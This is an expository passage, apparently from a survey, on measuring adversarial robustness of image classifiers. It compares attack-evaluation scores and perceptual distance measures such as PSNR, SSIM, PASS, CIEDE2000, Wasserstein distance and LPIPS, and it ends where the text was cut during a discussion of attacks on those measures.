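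AutoAttack still performs better under ℓ∞ at the usual budget, the setting used by the best-known leaderboards. It found more errors on 8 of the 13 test models, even when the competing attack was allowed 12,000 queries. The margins are small, 0.2 points on average and 0.9 at most, but an evaluator who only wants the standard ℓ∞ figure has no reason to switch.

AutoAttack moves on from an image once one of its four attacks succeeds, so it uses fewer queries on weak models than on robust ones. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, its average on the test models ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image. The combination's query count is known in advance, and those queries produce the whole curve. For one robust CIFAR-10 model, the combination gave 67.9% robust accuracy with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack gave 67.8% with an average of 6,687.

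The scores for whole curves also favour the combinations because their component attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier, which doesn't include AutoAttack. An error that only AutoAttack finds doesn't move the frontier, so it doesn't count against the combinations.

### Ranking models without choosing a budget

The ranking of models changes with the budget under ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. All ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking over the full range of budgets, although Scionis and colleagues found only one pair whose order reverses beyond the usual budget.

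Some of these shifts in the ranking are expected. At very small budgets, the models rank almost in order of clean accuracy, and at very large ones, most models' accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can change the order. The shifts therefore don't show that a small change to the usual budget would alter the ranking.

As an alternative, Scionis and colleagues propose a score for models, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the collection withstands, and these distances form a curve called the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Suppose one model withstands distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on three images, and another withstands 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The frontier is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, which adds up to 1.7, so the first model scores 1.4/1.7 = 0.82 and the second 1.2/1.7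 = 0.71.

The index still needs a norm, and the CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under ℓ∞ is only 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a single budget, but it also involves a choice, because it gives every size of perturbation the same weight. In the example, the first model scores better because of the third image, even though an attack with a budget of 0.25 fools it on the first image and fools the second model on none of the three. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose as well as the area.

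### What the scores depend on

Attack optimality compares an attack with the best results in a pool, not with the true minimum, so adding a new attack can change the scores of old ones and even their order. In the three-image example, A and B tied at 0.90. Suppose a third attack finds a distance of 0.45 on the third image and nothing better on the others. The frontier becomes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.45, and the integral now stops at 0.45, so A's distance of 0.5 on the second image no longer counts towards its score. A's score falls to 0.83 and B's to 0.67, which puts A ahead even though neither attack's perturbations have changed.

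The choice of models also affects the scores. AttackBench includes undefended and gradient-masking networks on which some attacks perform far worse, while most models in "Adversarial Frontiers" went through adversarial training. The 92.9 for DDN in AttackBench and the 99.6 for the ℓ2 combination in "Adversarial Frontiers" are not comparable, because they come from different pools, models and query limits.

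Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their pool of attacks so that others can measure new models against the same frontier. They acknowledge that the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AttackBench has the same weakness on its k-winners-take-all model. APGD scored above 90 on this model under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but Tramèr and colleagues needed gradients averaged over 20,000 noisy copies of an image to break an adversarially trained version of the defence. AttackBench allows only 2,000 queries per image, too few for any attack to do that, so the frontier for this model may lie far above the true minimum.

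## Measures of visual difference built from rules: structure, colour and alignment

Every score so far depends on a norm, which measures only how much each pixel value changes. If a picture of 224 × 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 672 colour values from 1 to 0. The picture looks practically the same, but the ℓ2 length of this change is √672 ≈ 25.9, more than eight times the usual budget of 3.0, and its ℓ∞ size is 1, the largest possible.

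In photographs too, a change that does less visible damage can have a larger pixel error. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a portrait of Einstein in several ways and recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. A small sideways shift and a slight rotation hardly reduced the visible quality but had MSEs of 871 and 590, while random noise that plainly spoiled the picture had an MSE of only 309.

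A norm also doesn't depend on the signs of the changes. Wang and Bovik added 20 levels to every pixel of a picture, which only made it brighter. When they gave the 20 levels a random sign at each pixel, the picture became speckled, although the change had the same size in every norm. A norm doesn't depend on the underlying image either. Noise that stands out on a smooth cheek disappears in patterned fabric, but its norm is the same in both places.

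Many proposed measures come closer to what people see. The ones in this section follow fixed rules, most of them drawn from research on vision. The next section covers measures that use features a neural network has learned.

### Peak signal-to-noise ratio

The most common figure in image processing looks like an alternative to the norms but isn't one. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE),

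where L is the range of the pixel values, either 255 or 1. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means more similar images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the MSE is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of coordinates d, so

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀ ‖δ‖₂.

For images of one size, PSNR is therefore the ℓ2 length on a logarithmic scale, and doubling the length lowers PSNR by 6 dB. Its one advantage over the length is that the term with d corrects for resolution, so a change of ±8/255 in every coordinate gives 30.1 dB at any resolution, and ±4/255 gives 36.1 dB. The usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet correspond to 40.9 dB and 42.2 dB.

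PSNR can be differentiated wherever the perturbation isn't zero, but its gradient points along the same line as that of the ℓ2 length, so using it in a search has no advantage over using that length. It also has the same blind spots. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) omits root-mean-square error and all ℓp distances because its attack mixes several norms in one image, but it reports PSNR, which carries the same information as root-mean-square error.

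### Structural similarity

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the assumption that human vision is adapted to picking out structure. Their structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two small patches, x and y, from the same place in the two images. It uses the mean brightness of each patch (μx and μy), the standard deviation of each (σx and σy), and their covariance σxy, which shows whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Three terms compare the patches:

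- Luminance: l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)
- Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)
- Structure: s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The first term equals 1 when the two patches have the same mean, and the second equals 1 when they have the same standard deviation. Both fall as these values diverge. The third term is nearly the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it can be negative. SSIM is the product of the three terms and equals 1 only for identical patches.

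The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is very dark or very flat. Wang and colleagues set C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2. For pixel values from 0 to 1, that gives C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. With this choice of C₃, the product simplifies to

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)].

The score for a whole image is the average of the scores from an 11 × 11 pixel window that slides across it one pixel at a time. Pixels near the centre of the window count more, following a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.

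Three examples show how the terms work, each changing every pixel by exactly 8/255. The first two start from a flat grey patch with the value 0.5. The third starts from a textured patch with the same mean and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of about 25 levels), and adds noise uncorrelated with the texture.

| Patch | Change | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
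| Flat grey | every pixel 8/255 brighter | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Flat grey | checkerboard of +8/255 and −8/255 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Textured | noise of +8/255 and −8/255 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the original patch has no variance and no covariance with the new one, so the formula reduces to C₂ / (σy² + C₂) = 0.0009 / (0.000984 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.48. In the third row, it gives (0.02 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.010984 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.96. All three changes have the same size in every norm, so an attack guided by a norm would not favour any of them. However, a perturbation made of signs lowers SSIM far more in a clear sky than in a lawn.

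### What the constants decide

Wang and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and report that the exact values mattered little in their experiments, but the values matter a great deal on flat patches. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or 7.65 levels, to a flat patch gives an SSIM of 0.5, because the noise variance equals C₂. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is almost equal to that standard deviation. Halving the 0.03 in the definition of C₂ would lower the checkerboard's score from 0.48 to 0.19.

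A mistake in L distorts the score more. If a program leaves L at 255 while the pixel values run from 0 to 1, C₂ becomes 58.5, which is far larger than any variance in the image. The checkerboard then scores 0.99998, and almost any other change would score about the same. Anyone who reports SSIM should therefore state L, both constants and the window.

The luminance term follows Weber's law, by which how noticeable a change in brightness is depends on its size relative to the starting brightness. Brightening a patch by 8/255 gives a luminance term of 0.998 at a grey level of 0.5, 0.964 at a level of 0.1, and only 0.09 on pure black, although the result still looks nearly black. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

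### Where SSIM goes wrong

SSIM handles small movements badly because it compares patches at fixed positions. The table shows some of Wang and Bovik's results for the Einstein portrait, with PSNR computed from the MSE. The last column gives scores for a variant of SSIM that they describe as a remedy.

| Alteration | MSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of brightness | 309 | 23.2 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
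| Contrast stretch | 306 | 23.3 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 23.2 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 23.2 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Blur | 308 | 23.2 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Slight zoom out | 694 | 19.7 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Shift to the right | 871 | 18.7 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Slight rotation | 590 | 20.4 | 0.549 | 0.917 |

In the first five rows, the MSE is almost constant, but SSIM separates harmless changes from damaging ones. In the last three rows, SSIM fails in the same way as the MSE, and the shifted portrait scores lower than the heavily compressed one.

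The complex wavelet version, CW-SSIM, splits the images into small wave patterns and compares those. A shift changes the phase of neighbouring waves by about the same amount, so CW-SSIM checks whether the phase changes are consistent instead of whether the pixels match. This raises the shifted portrait's score to 0.933, but it also raises the noisy portrait's score to 0.814, and what most attacks add is closer to noise than to a shift.

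SSIM also usually leaves out colour, because programs often convert both images to grey first. With the common weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, adding 8 levels of red and removing 4 of green leaves the grey value almost unchanged. SSIM is then practically 1, however visible the tint is. Wang and colleagues found that adding the colour components made little difference in their tests, but they warn against assuming this in general. Those tests used 344 JPEG and JPEG2000 images, so they cover compression damage but not adversarial perturbations.

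SSIM is differentiable, so a gradient search can use it in its objective. Its inventors tested it with such a search. They added noise to a picture until the MSE was 2,500 (a root-mean-square error of 50 levels per pixel) and the SSIM was 0.30, then followed the gradient of SSIM up and down while holding the MSE fixed. Maximising SSIM raised it to 0.93 and kept the picture's fine structure well preserved, while minimising it brought it down to −0.54 and reversed the contrast in parts of the picture. A strict limit on SSIM is harder to enforce, because there is no simple projection like those for the ℓp norms. 1 − SSIM isn't a true distance, since it can violate the triangle inequality (the difference between two images can be larger than the sum of their differences from a third).

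### Aligning the images first

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, dealt with movement by undoing it before the comparison. They argued that a perturbed image need not be indistinguishable from the original, as long as it could pass for another view of the same thing. A face-recognition system, for example, should accept a face from a slightly different angle. Their Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) therefore has two steps:

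1. Find the homography that best aligns the perturbed image x̃ with the original x. A homography is a 3 × 3 matrix that can shift, rotate, scale and tilt a flat picture.
2. Compute the SSIM of the aligned image and the original.

PASS(x̃, x) = SSIM(ψ(x̃, x), x), where ψ aligns x̃ with x. The program subtracts each image's mean and scales the result to unit length as a vector, then chooses the alignment that brings the two results closest together. Differences in brightness or contrast therefore don't affect the alignment, but they still affect the SSIM score.

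Rozsa and colleagues used PASS to compare three ways of choosing a direction in which to change an image. The first, from FGSM, uses the sign of the gradient. The second, which they call fast gradient value, uses the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The third, hot/cold, aims at a chosen class. It keeps a positive value for the target class's logit and a negative one for the current class's, sets the rest to zero, and backpropagates the result to the pixels. For each direction, a line search finds the smallest step that causes an error.

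One of their examples is a handwritten 9 from MNIST:

| Direction | New label | PASS | Largest change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient value | 4 | 0.979 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, most similar class | 4 | 0.977 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, second most similar class | 2 | 0.965 | 24 |

The norms rank these three images in the same order as PASS, so the example gives no reason to prefer PASS. But ℓ∞ and PASS disagree about sign perturbations, which had noticeably smaller ℓ∞ sizes than the fast gradient value perturbations across the MNIST images but lower PASS scores. Rozsa and colleagues attribute this to the sign method changing almost all of the background, while the raw gradient concentrates on the digit.

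Alignment probably has little to do with that result, because none of these attacks moves or turns the digit. The difference most likely comes from SSIM, whose scores drop sharply on flat black areas. Rozsa and colleagues call PASS more consistent with human perception than the norms, but they report no test with people.

They also proposed defining an adversarial image as one that causes an error and has a PASS of at least τ, a threshold that they say depends on the network and dataset. When they selected perturbed ImageNet images for training, they required a PASS above 0.99, and about 250,000 of 300,000 qualified. *Facial Attributes* (2018) uses 0.95 for faces. All three versions of the 9 count as adversarial at 0.95 and none do at 0.99, so a success rate based on PASS means little without the threshold.

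PASS doesn't measure any movement that the alignment can undo, including some movements that change the true class. A 6 turned upside down reads as a 9, but it would score close to 1 against the original if the program found the rotation. A local distortion, such as a bent line, still lowers the score because one homography applies to the whole picture. The version that *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) describes converts both images to grey, so it doesn't measure differences in colour either.

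The alignment step makes PASS awkward to differentiate. One version searches for the homography iteratively, stopping after 100 iterations or when the improvement falls below a tolerance of 0.01. An attack could hold the alignment fixed and use SSIM's gradient, but that gradient would not account for how the perturbation changes the alignment. Researchers have mostly used PASS to score finished images.

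### Colour difference

On a standard screen, adding 8 levels to green changes the brightness about ten times as much as adding 8 levels to blue, because green supplies about 72% of the brightness of white light and blue about 7%. The visibility of a change also depends on the pixel's original colour, since people notice a slight tint on grey more easily than a slight change in an already strong colour.

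CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, accounts for both effects. It first converts each colour from red, green and blue to a lightness L between 0 and 100 and two coordinates, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. The distance from grey in these two coordinates is the chroma C, and the direction is the hue. The difference between two colours is then

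ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ].

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The divisors S_L, S_C and S_H shrink each difference where people are less sensitive to it, and the term with R corrects for an irregularity among blues. The chroma divisor is S_C = 1 + 0.045C̄, where C̄ is the average chroma of the two colours. It is 1 for greys and 5.5 at a chroma of 100, so the same change in chroma counts for much less in a vivid colour than in a grey.

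The table shows the formula's results for steps of 8 levels in the standard sRGB colour space. By a common rule of thumb, people can just notice a ΔE of about 1 between two uniform patches side by side.

| Starting colour (red, green, blue) | Change | ΔE |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | +8 in all three | 2.9 |
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | +8 in green | 6.8 |
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | +8 in blue | 4.5 |
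| Strong green (0, 200, 0) | +8 in green | 2.0 |

All four changes have the same ℓ∞ size. The first is √3 times as large as the others in ℓ2, but its ΔE is less than half that of the green step alone, because it adds no tint to the grey. The same green step has a ΔE of 6.8 on grey and 2.0 on green.

CIEDE2000 compares single colours without accounting for their arrangement. The uniform brightening and the checkerboard from the SSIM example both have a ΔE of about 3 at every pixel, although their SSIM scores are 0.998 and 0.48. Shifting an image by one pixel also produces large differences along sharp edges. Because the scale describes uniform patches, it can overstate how visible fine colour noise is. People see fine colour detail poorly, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

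The formula has a gradient for most pairs of colours, but an attack is likely to encounter the exceptions. The square root has no gradient at zero difference, so a search that starts from the unchanged image needs a small random step or a small constant under the root. Hue is undefined for pure grey. The formula also averages the two hues, and this average jumps when they are exactly opposite, as with a reddish grey and a greenish grey. The jump has little effect near grey because the weights depend on chroma.

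### The cost of moving light

Wasserstein distance treats an image as piles of sand, one per pixel, and measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a limit on adversarial perturbations. They divide the pixel values of each image by their sum, so that both images have a total mass of 1. A transport plan Π lists how much mass Π_ij goes from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between these pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

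d_W(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Π_ij C_ij, where each row i of Π adds up to x_i and each column j to y_j.

A row of four pixels might have masses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second gives a mass times distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and moving it to the fourth gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Every norm gives the two changes the same size, because in both cases one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1.

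Moving a whole digit one pixel across a black background gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, because all the mass moves by one pixel. A radius of 0.1 allows only a tenth of the mass to move that far, so it rules out a one-pixel shift of the digit, even though shifts are the usual argument for Wasserstein distance. Wong and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 was enough to lower an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. On MNIST, their attack succeeded on 50% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1.

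Such a radius allows a lot of fine noise, because moving light between neighbouring pixels adds little to the Wasserstein distance. The checkerboard of ±8/255 on flat grey takes about 6.3% of the light from half the pixels and moves it one pixel, which gives a distance of 0.031. A radius of 0.1 would permit a checkerboard of about ±25 levels, three times the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see.

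The measure also ignores overall brightness, because the first step divides it out. If every pixel value is halved, the distance from the original image is zero. Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a colour channel, so no transport plan can move light from green to red. Their limit on distance therefore rules out any uniform tint that makes this shift, however faint.

Computing the exact distance means solving a linear program with one variable for every pair of pixels, which is about a million variables for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image and 2.5 billion for a 224 × 224 image. Wong and colleagues reduced the work by letting mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and by adding an entropy term, which allows a fast approximate solution by Sinkhorn iteration. The entropy term also smooths the distance, which in its exact form has a gradient almost everywhere but has kinks where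 the optimal transport plan changes.

Wong and colleagues use the approximation to bring an image back within the permitted radius at each step of their attack, and they point out that the result never lies outside it. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured exact distances for radii of 0.5 and 1.0 and found that the images ended up far inside the limit. Because the attack changed images much less than it was allowed to, accuracies measured with it overstate robustness.

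### Different measures, different rankings

When perturbations differ in character, the one that appears least visible can depend on the measure used. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight ways of perturbing photographs to stop image generators from imitating the person in them. The perturbations come from the same kind of gradient search under an ℓ∞ budget, although the target is a generator rather than a classifier. The table shows results for six of the methods on face pictures at a budget of 16/255, with the rank among all eight in brackets.

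| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGM | 29.0 (1) | 0.692 (1) | 3,413 (1) |
| SimAC | 28.1 (2) | 0.650 (2) | 3,775 (2) |
| AdvDM | 27.9 (3) | 0.619 (4, tied) | 4,133 (7) |
| MetaCloak | 27.5 (4) | 0.640 (3) | 3,881 (3) |
| PhotoGuard | 27.2 (7) | 0.595 (8) | 4,129 (6) |
| ASPL | 27.1 (8) | 0.605 (6) | 4,410 (8) |

The CIEDE2000 figures are far too large to be per-pixel averages. They are probably Euclidean lengths over all 512 × 512 pixels, in which case 3,413 corresponds to a ΔE of about 6.7 per pixel.

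The same two methods rank highest by all three measures, but AdvDM comes third by PSNR and seventh by colour difference. Its perturbations may change tint more and lightness less than those of the other methods. At a budget of 4/255, MetaCloak comes first by all three measures, while FSGM, the best at 16/255, drops to seventh.

Limits set with different measures are even harder to compare. No direct conversion exists between the size of an ℓp perturbation and that of a Wasserstein perturbation, according to appliedAI, a German research institute. A researcher can measure the success rates of an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and a Wasserstein attack at 0.1, but can't tell from those two limits which attack made the less visible change.

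## Measures computed from neural network features

Measures such as SSIM and CIEDE2000 miss visual differences that their rules don't cover. Another approach uses a neural network trained to recognize images. Its layers turn an image into thousands of numbers, called features, that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. Two images with similar features often look alike to people, so the distance between their features can serve as a perceptual distance, a number meant to track how different two images look.

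### LPIPS step by step

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical images score 0 and higher scores mean larger differences.

LPIPS uses a trained network such as AlexNet or VGG. The output of a convolutional layer is a grid of positions, and each position has one value per channel, which shows how strongly a certain pattern appears there. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels. The computation has four steps:

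1. Pass both images through the network and keep the outputs of the five layers.
2. At each position in each layer, divide the list of channel values by its Euclidean length.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, with ŷ for the normalized features of a layer, w for its weights and ⊙ for multiplication channel by channel:

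d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of [ average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)‖₂² ].

Suppose a layer has two channels and a grid of four positions. At one position, the channel values are 3 and 4 for the original image and 4 and 3 for the perturbed one. Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. Multiplying these differences by channel weights of 1 and 0.5 and then squaring gives 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.05. If the other three positions don't change, the layer contributes 0.05/4 = 0.0125 to the distance.

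The normalization in step 2 removes the overall strength of the features. If the perturbed image had values 6 and 8, they would also become (0.6, 0.8), and the distance at that position would be 0. If every weight is 1, step 3 gives twice the cosine distance, a standard measure of the angle between two lists of numbers.

LPIPS has no unit, and its scale depends on the network and the weights. The same pair of images will generally get different values with AlexNet and VGG, so a paper that reports LPIPS should name the network.

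### The answers behind the weights

Zhang and colleagues set the weights using people's judgments of image similarity. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a person sees a reference image and two altered versions of it and says which is closer to the reference. The researchers collected about 484,000 of these answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and called the dataset BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity).

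People judged image patches of 64 × 64 pixels, taking about three seconds per answer. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that people would focus on low-level differences rather than on what the picture shows. Some patches had ordinary distortions such as noise, blur, colour changes, small shifts and JPEG compression. Others had the kinds of flaws that image-processing networks produce. A third group, kept for testing, came from real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour pictures or insert video frames, and none of the three groups included adversarial perturbations.

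During fitting, a small extra network receives the LPIPS distances of the two altered patches and predicts which one people preferred. Training adjusts this network and the channel weights together and leaves the image network unchanged. LPIPS with AlexNet has 1,152 channel weights. They can't go below 0, because a larger difference in some feature should never make two images count as more alike. About half of them ended up at exactly 0, which means LPIPS ignores those channels. The share was 80% in the first layer, which computes the simplest features, and 28% in the last.

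### Agreement with people

Each test triplet had answers from five people, who often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues scored a measure on each triplet by the share of people who made the same choice. If four people prefer the first patch and one the second, a measure that picks the first scores 80%. A sixth person who picks the first with probability 0.8 would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average. The human figure in the table is an average of this kind, so a measure that always picked the majority's choice could exceed it. Random guessing scores 50%.

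| Measure | Ordinary distortions | Flaws from networks | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, all weights equal | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, fitted weights) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Another person | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

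SSIM did no better than ℓ2 on average, partly because many of the distortions move or warp the patch. LPIPS closed 6.6 points of the 10.7-point gap between ℓ2 and people. The features themselves accounted for 5.7 of those points, and fitting the weights added the other 0.9.

The features had to come from a trained network, but the training did not require labelled images. A network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles scored 68.1% and one trained to generate pictures scored 68.4%, both close to AlexNet. Retraining all of AlexNet on people's answers, rather than only the channel weights, raised its score on the two sets of artificial distortions from 78.7% to 80.6%. But it lowered the score on the real programs from 65.3% to 64.3%, so the retrained network had partly learned the peculiarities of the distortions in its training data.

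Zhang and colleagues also found that networks whose features were better for classification tended to match human judgments more closely (a correlation of 0.64 across training methods). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which this relation can be negative, so a more accurate classifier may not make a better measure. The paper also questions whether deep features are needed and proposes a distance based on linear prediction instead.

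In a 2AFC test, people judge which of two changes is larger, but not whether they would notice either one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they showed people a patch for one second, then another after a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted patches. Measures that did well on the first test also predicted these mistakes well, with a correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts ordinary distortions in roughly the right order, but only indirect evidence that it does so for adversarial perturbations.

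### What DISTS, CLIP and DreamSim change

LPIPS compares features position by position, so a slight misalignment of the two images can still raise it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) describes two ways that DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) deals with this. First, DISTS compares figures computed over the whole image, such as the average strength of a feature, which stays the same if the feature moves a few pixels. Second, it changes how the network shrinks its feature grids. The usual method, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small window, while DISTS combines the squares of all the values, which blurs the grid slightly. On BAPPS, DISTS scored 68.9%, about a percentage point below LPIPS with AlexNet.

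CLIP gives up positions entirely. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on a huge collection of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The image encoder φ turns a whole picture into one vector. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use this distance:

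d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂))).

If the cosine is 0.98, the distance is √(1 − 0.98) ≈ 0.14. Two different images have a distance of 0 if the encoder gives them vectors that point in the same direction.

DreamSim joins the vectors of three encoders: two versions of CLIP, and DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. Its designers then fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS, another set of 2AFC answers. The pictures in NIGHTS are synthetic and high-resolution, and they differ in properties such as pose, viewpoint, the colour of the main object and the number of objects.

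| Measure | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B encoder) | 87.2 | 68.2 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 73.1 |

Croce and colleagues measured these scores by treating each triplet as having one right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit, so the two sets of BAPPS figures are probably not comparable.

The judgments in NIGHTS can depend on content, as when someone says that a picture of two dogs is closer to another picture of two dogs than to one of three. A high score on NIGHTS is therefore good evidence that a measure can find similar pictures, but weak evidence that it can tell whether fine noise is visible. BAPPS is more relevant to visibility because its patches contain noise and other small distortions.

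### Reading an LPIPS value

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) gives LPIPS and SSIM values for 216,000 adversarial images, most of them AI-generated. The dataset is for testing detectors of AI-generated images, and its perturbations come from ten-step attacks on seven such detectors at once. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all images.

| ℓ∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
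| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Both measures change in the expected direction, but neither is proportional to the budget. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the mean LPIPS by 2.7, and doubling it again to 32/255 multiplied it by 1.7. Part of this unevenness may come from the attack's step size, because larger steps tend to leave more pixels at the limit. The step size was 32% of the budget at 8/255, 48% at 16/255 and 24% at 32/255.

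The standard deviations are large. An image one standard deviation above the mean at 8/255 has an LPIPS of 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the mean at 16/255 has an LPIPS of 0.11, despite the doubled budget. LPIPS depends on the image as much as on the budget, just as the same noise lowered SSIM far more on flat grey than on texture in the earlier examples. Reporting the mean without the standard deviation can therefore hide many images whose perturbations are much more visible than average.

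Eddoubi and colleagues say that a low LPIPS supports a claim of low measured distortion, but not a claim that people can't see the change. For that reason they don't call their perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255.

An evaluator may still want an LPIPS limit below which a change counts as invisible, and the choice of limit can decide the result. With a limit of 0.2, the average RAID image would pass at 8/255 and fail at 16/255. With a limit of 0.01, it would fail at all three budgets. Neither number follows from how LPIPS was built. The 2AFC answers only rank the two changes in each pair. Zhang and colleagues report how well each measure orders the patches in the same-or-different test, but not the distance at which people start to notice a difference. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore say which viewers, pictures and network it came from.

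Even a very strict limit on LPIPS can allow a large local change, because LPIPS averages distances over positions. If a plain blot covers 1% of a picture and raises the distance there to 0.5, while the features elsewhere stay the same, the LPIPS of the whole picture is only about 0.005, which is below the stricter of the two limits.

A claim of invisibility is plausible without LPIPS if the pixel change is small enough. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) attacks image compressors with perturbations that keep PSNR between 50 and 55 dB, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.45 to 0.8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes at least ten times as large.

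### Fooling the measure

LPIPS is a neural network, so a gradient search can find small perturbations that greatly change its value. Ghildyal and Liu tested LPIPS and several other measures on the BAPPS dataset. To have clear right answers, they kept only the 12,227 triplets for which all five people had chosen the same altered patch as closer to the reference. For each measure, they then perturbed the altered patch with the smaller measured distance from the reference, trying to make that distance larger than the other patch's.

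Their search maximizes the loss

J = ( s_other / (s_other + s_adv) − 1 )²,

where s_adv is the distance from the reference to the patch under attack and s_other is the distance to the other patch. If the distances start at 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is (0.4/0.6 − 1)² ≈ 0.11. When s_adv has risen to 0.4, the two patches tie and the loss is 0.25. Any higher loss means the ranking has reversed.

Ghildyal and Liu used three attacks from image classification. FGSM could change each value by up to 6.4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, and PGD, with 30 steps, by up to 3.8 levels. (They give these limits as 0.05 and 0.03, on pixel values from −1 to 1.) The third attack changes a single pixel and uses only the measure's output, not its gradient. The table shows the percentage of rankings on which each measure agreed with people before the attack, and the percentage of those correct rankings that each attack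 reversed.

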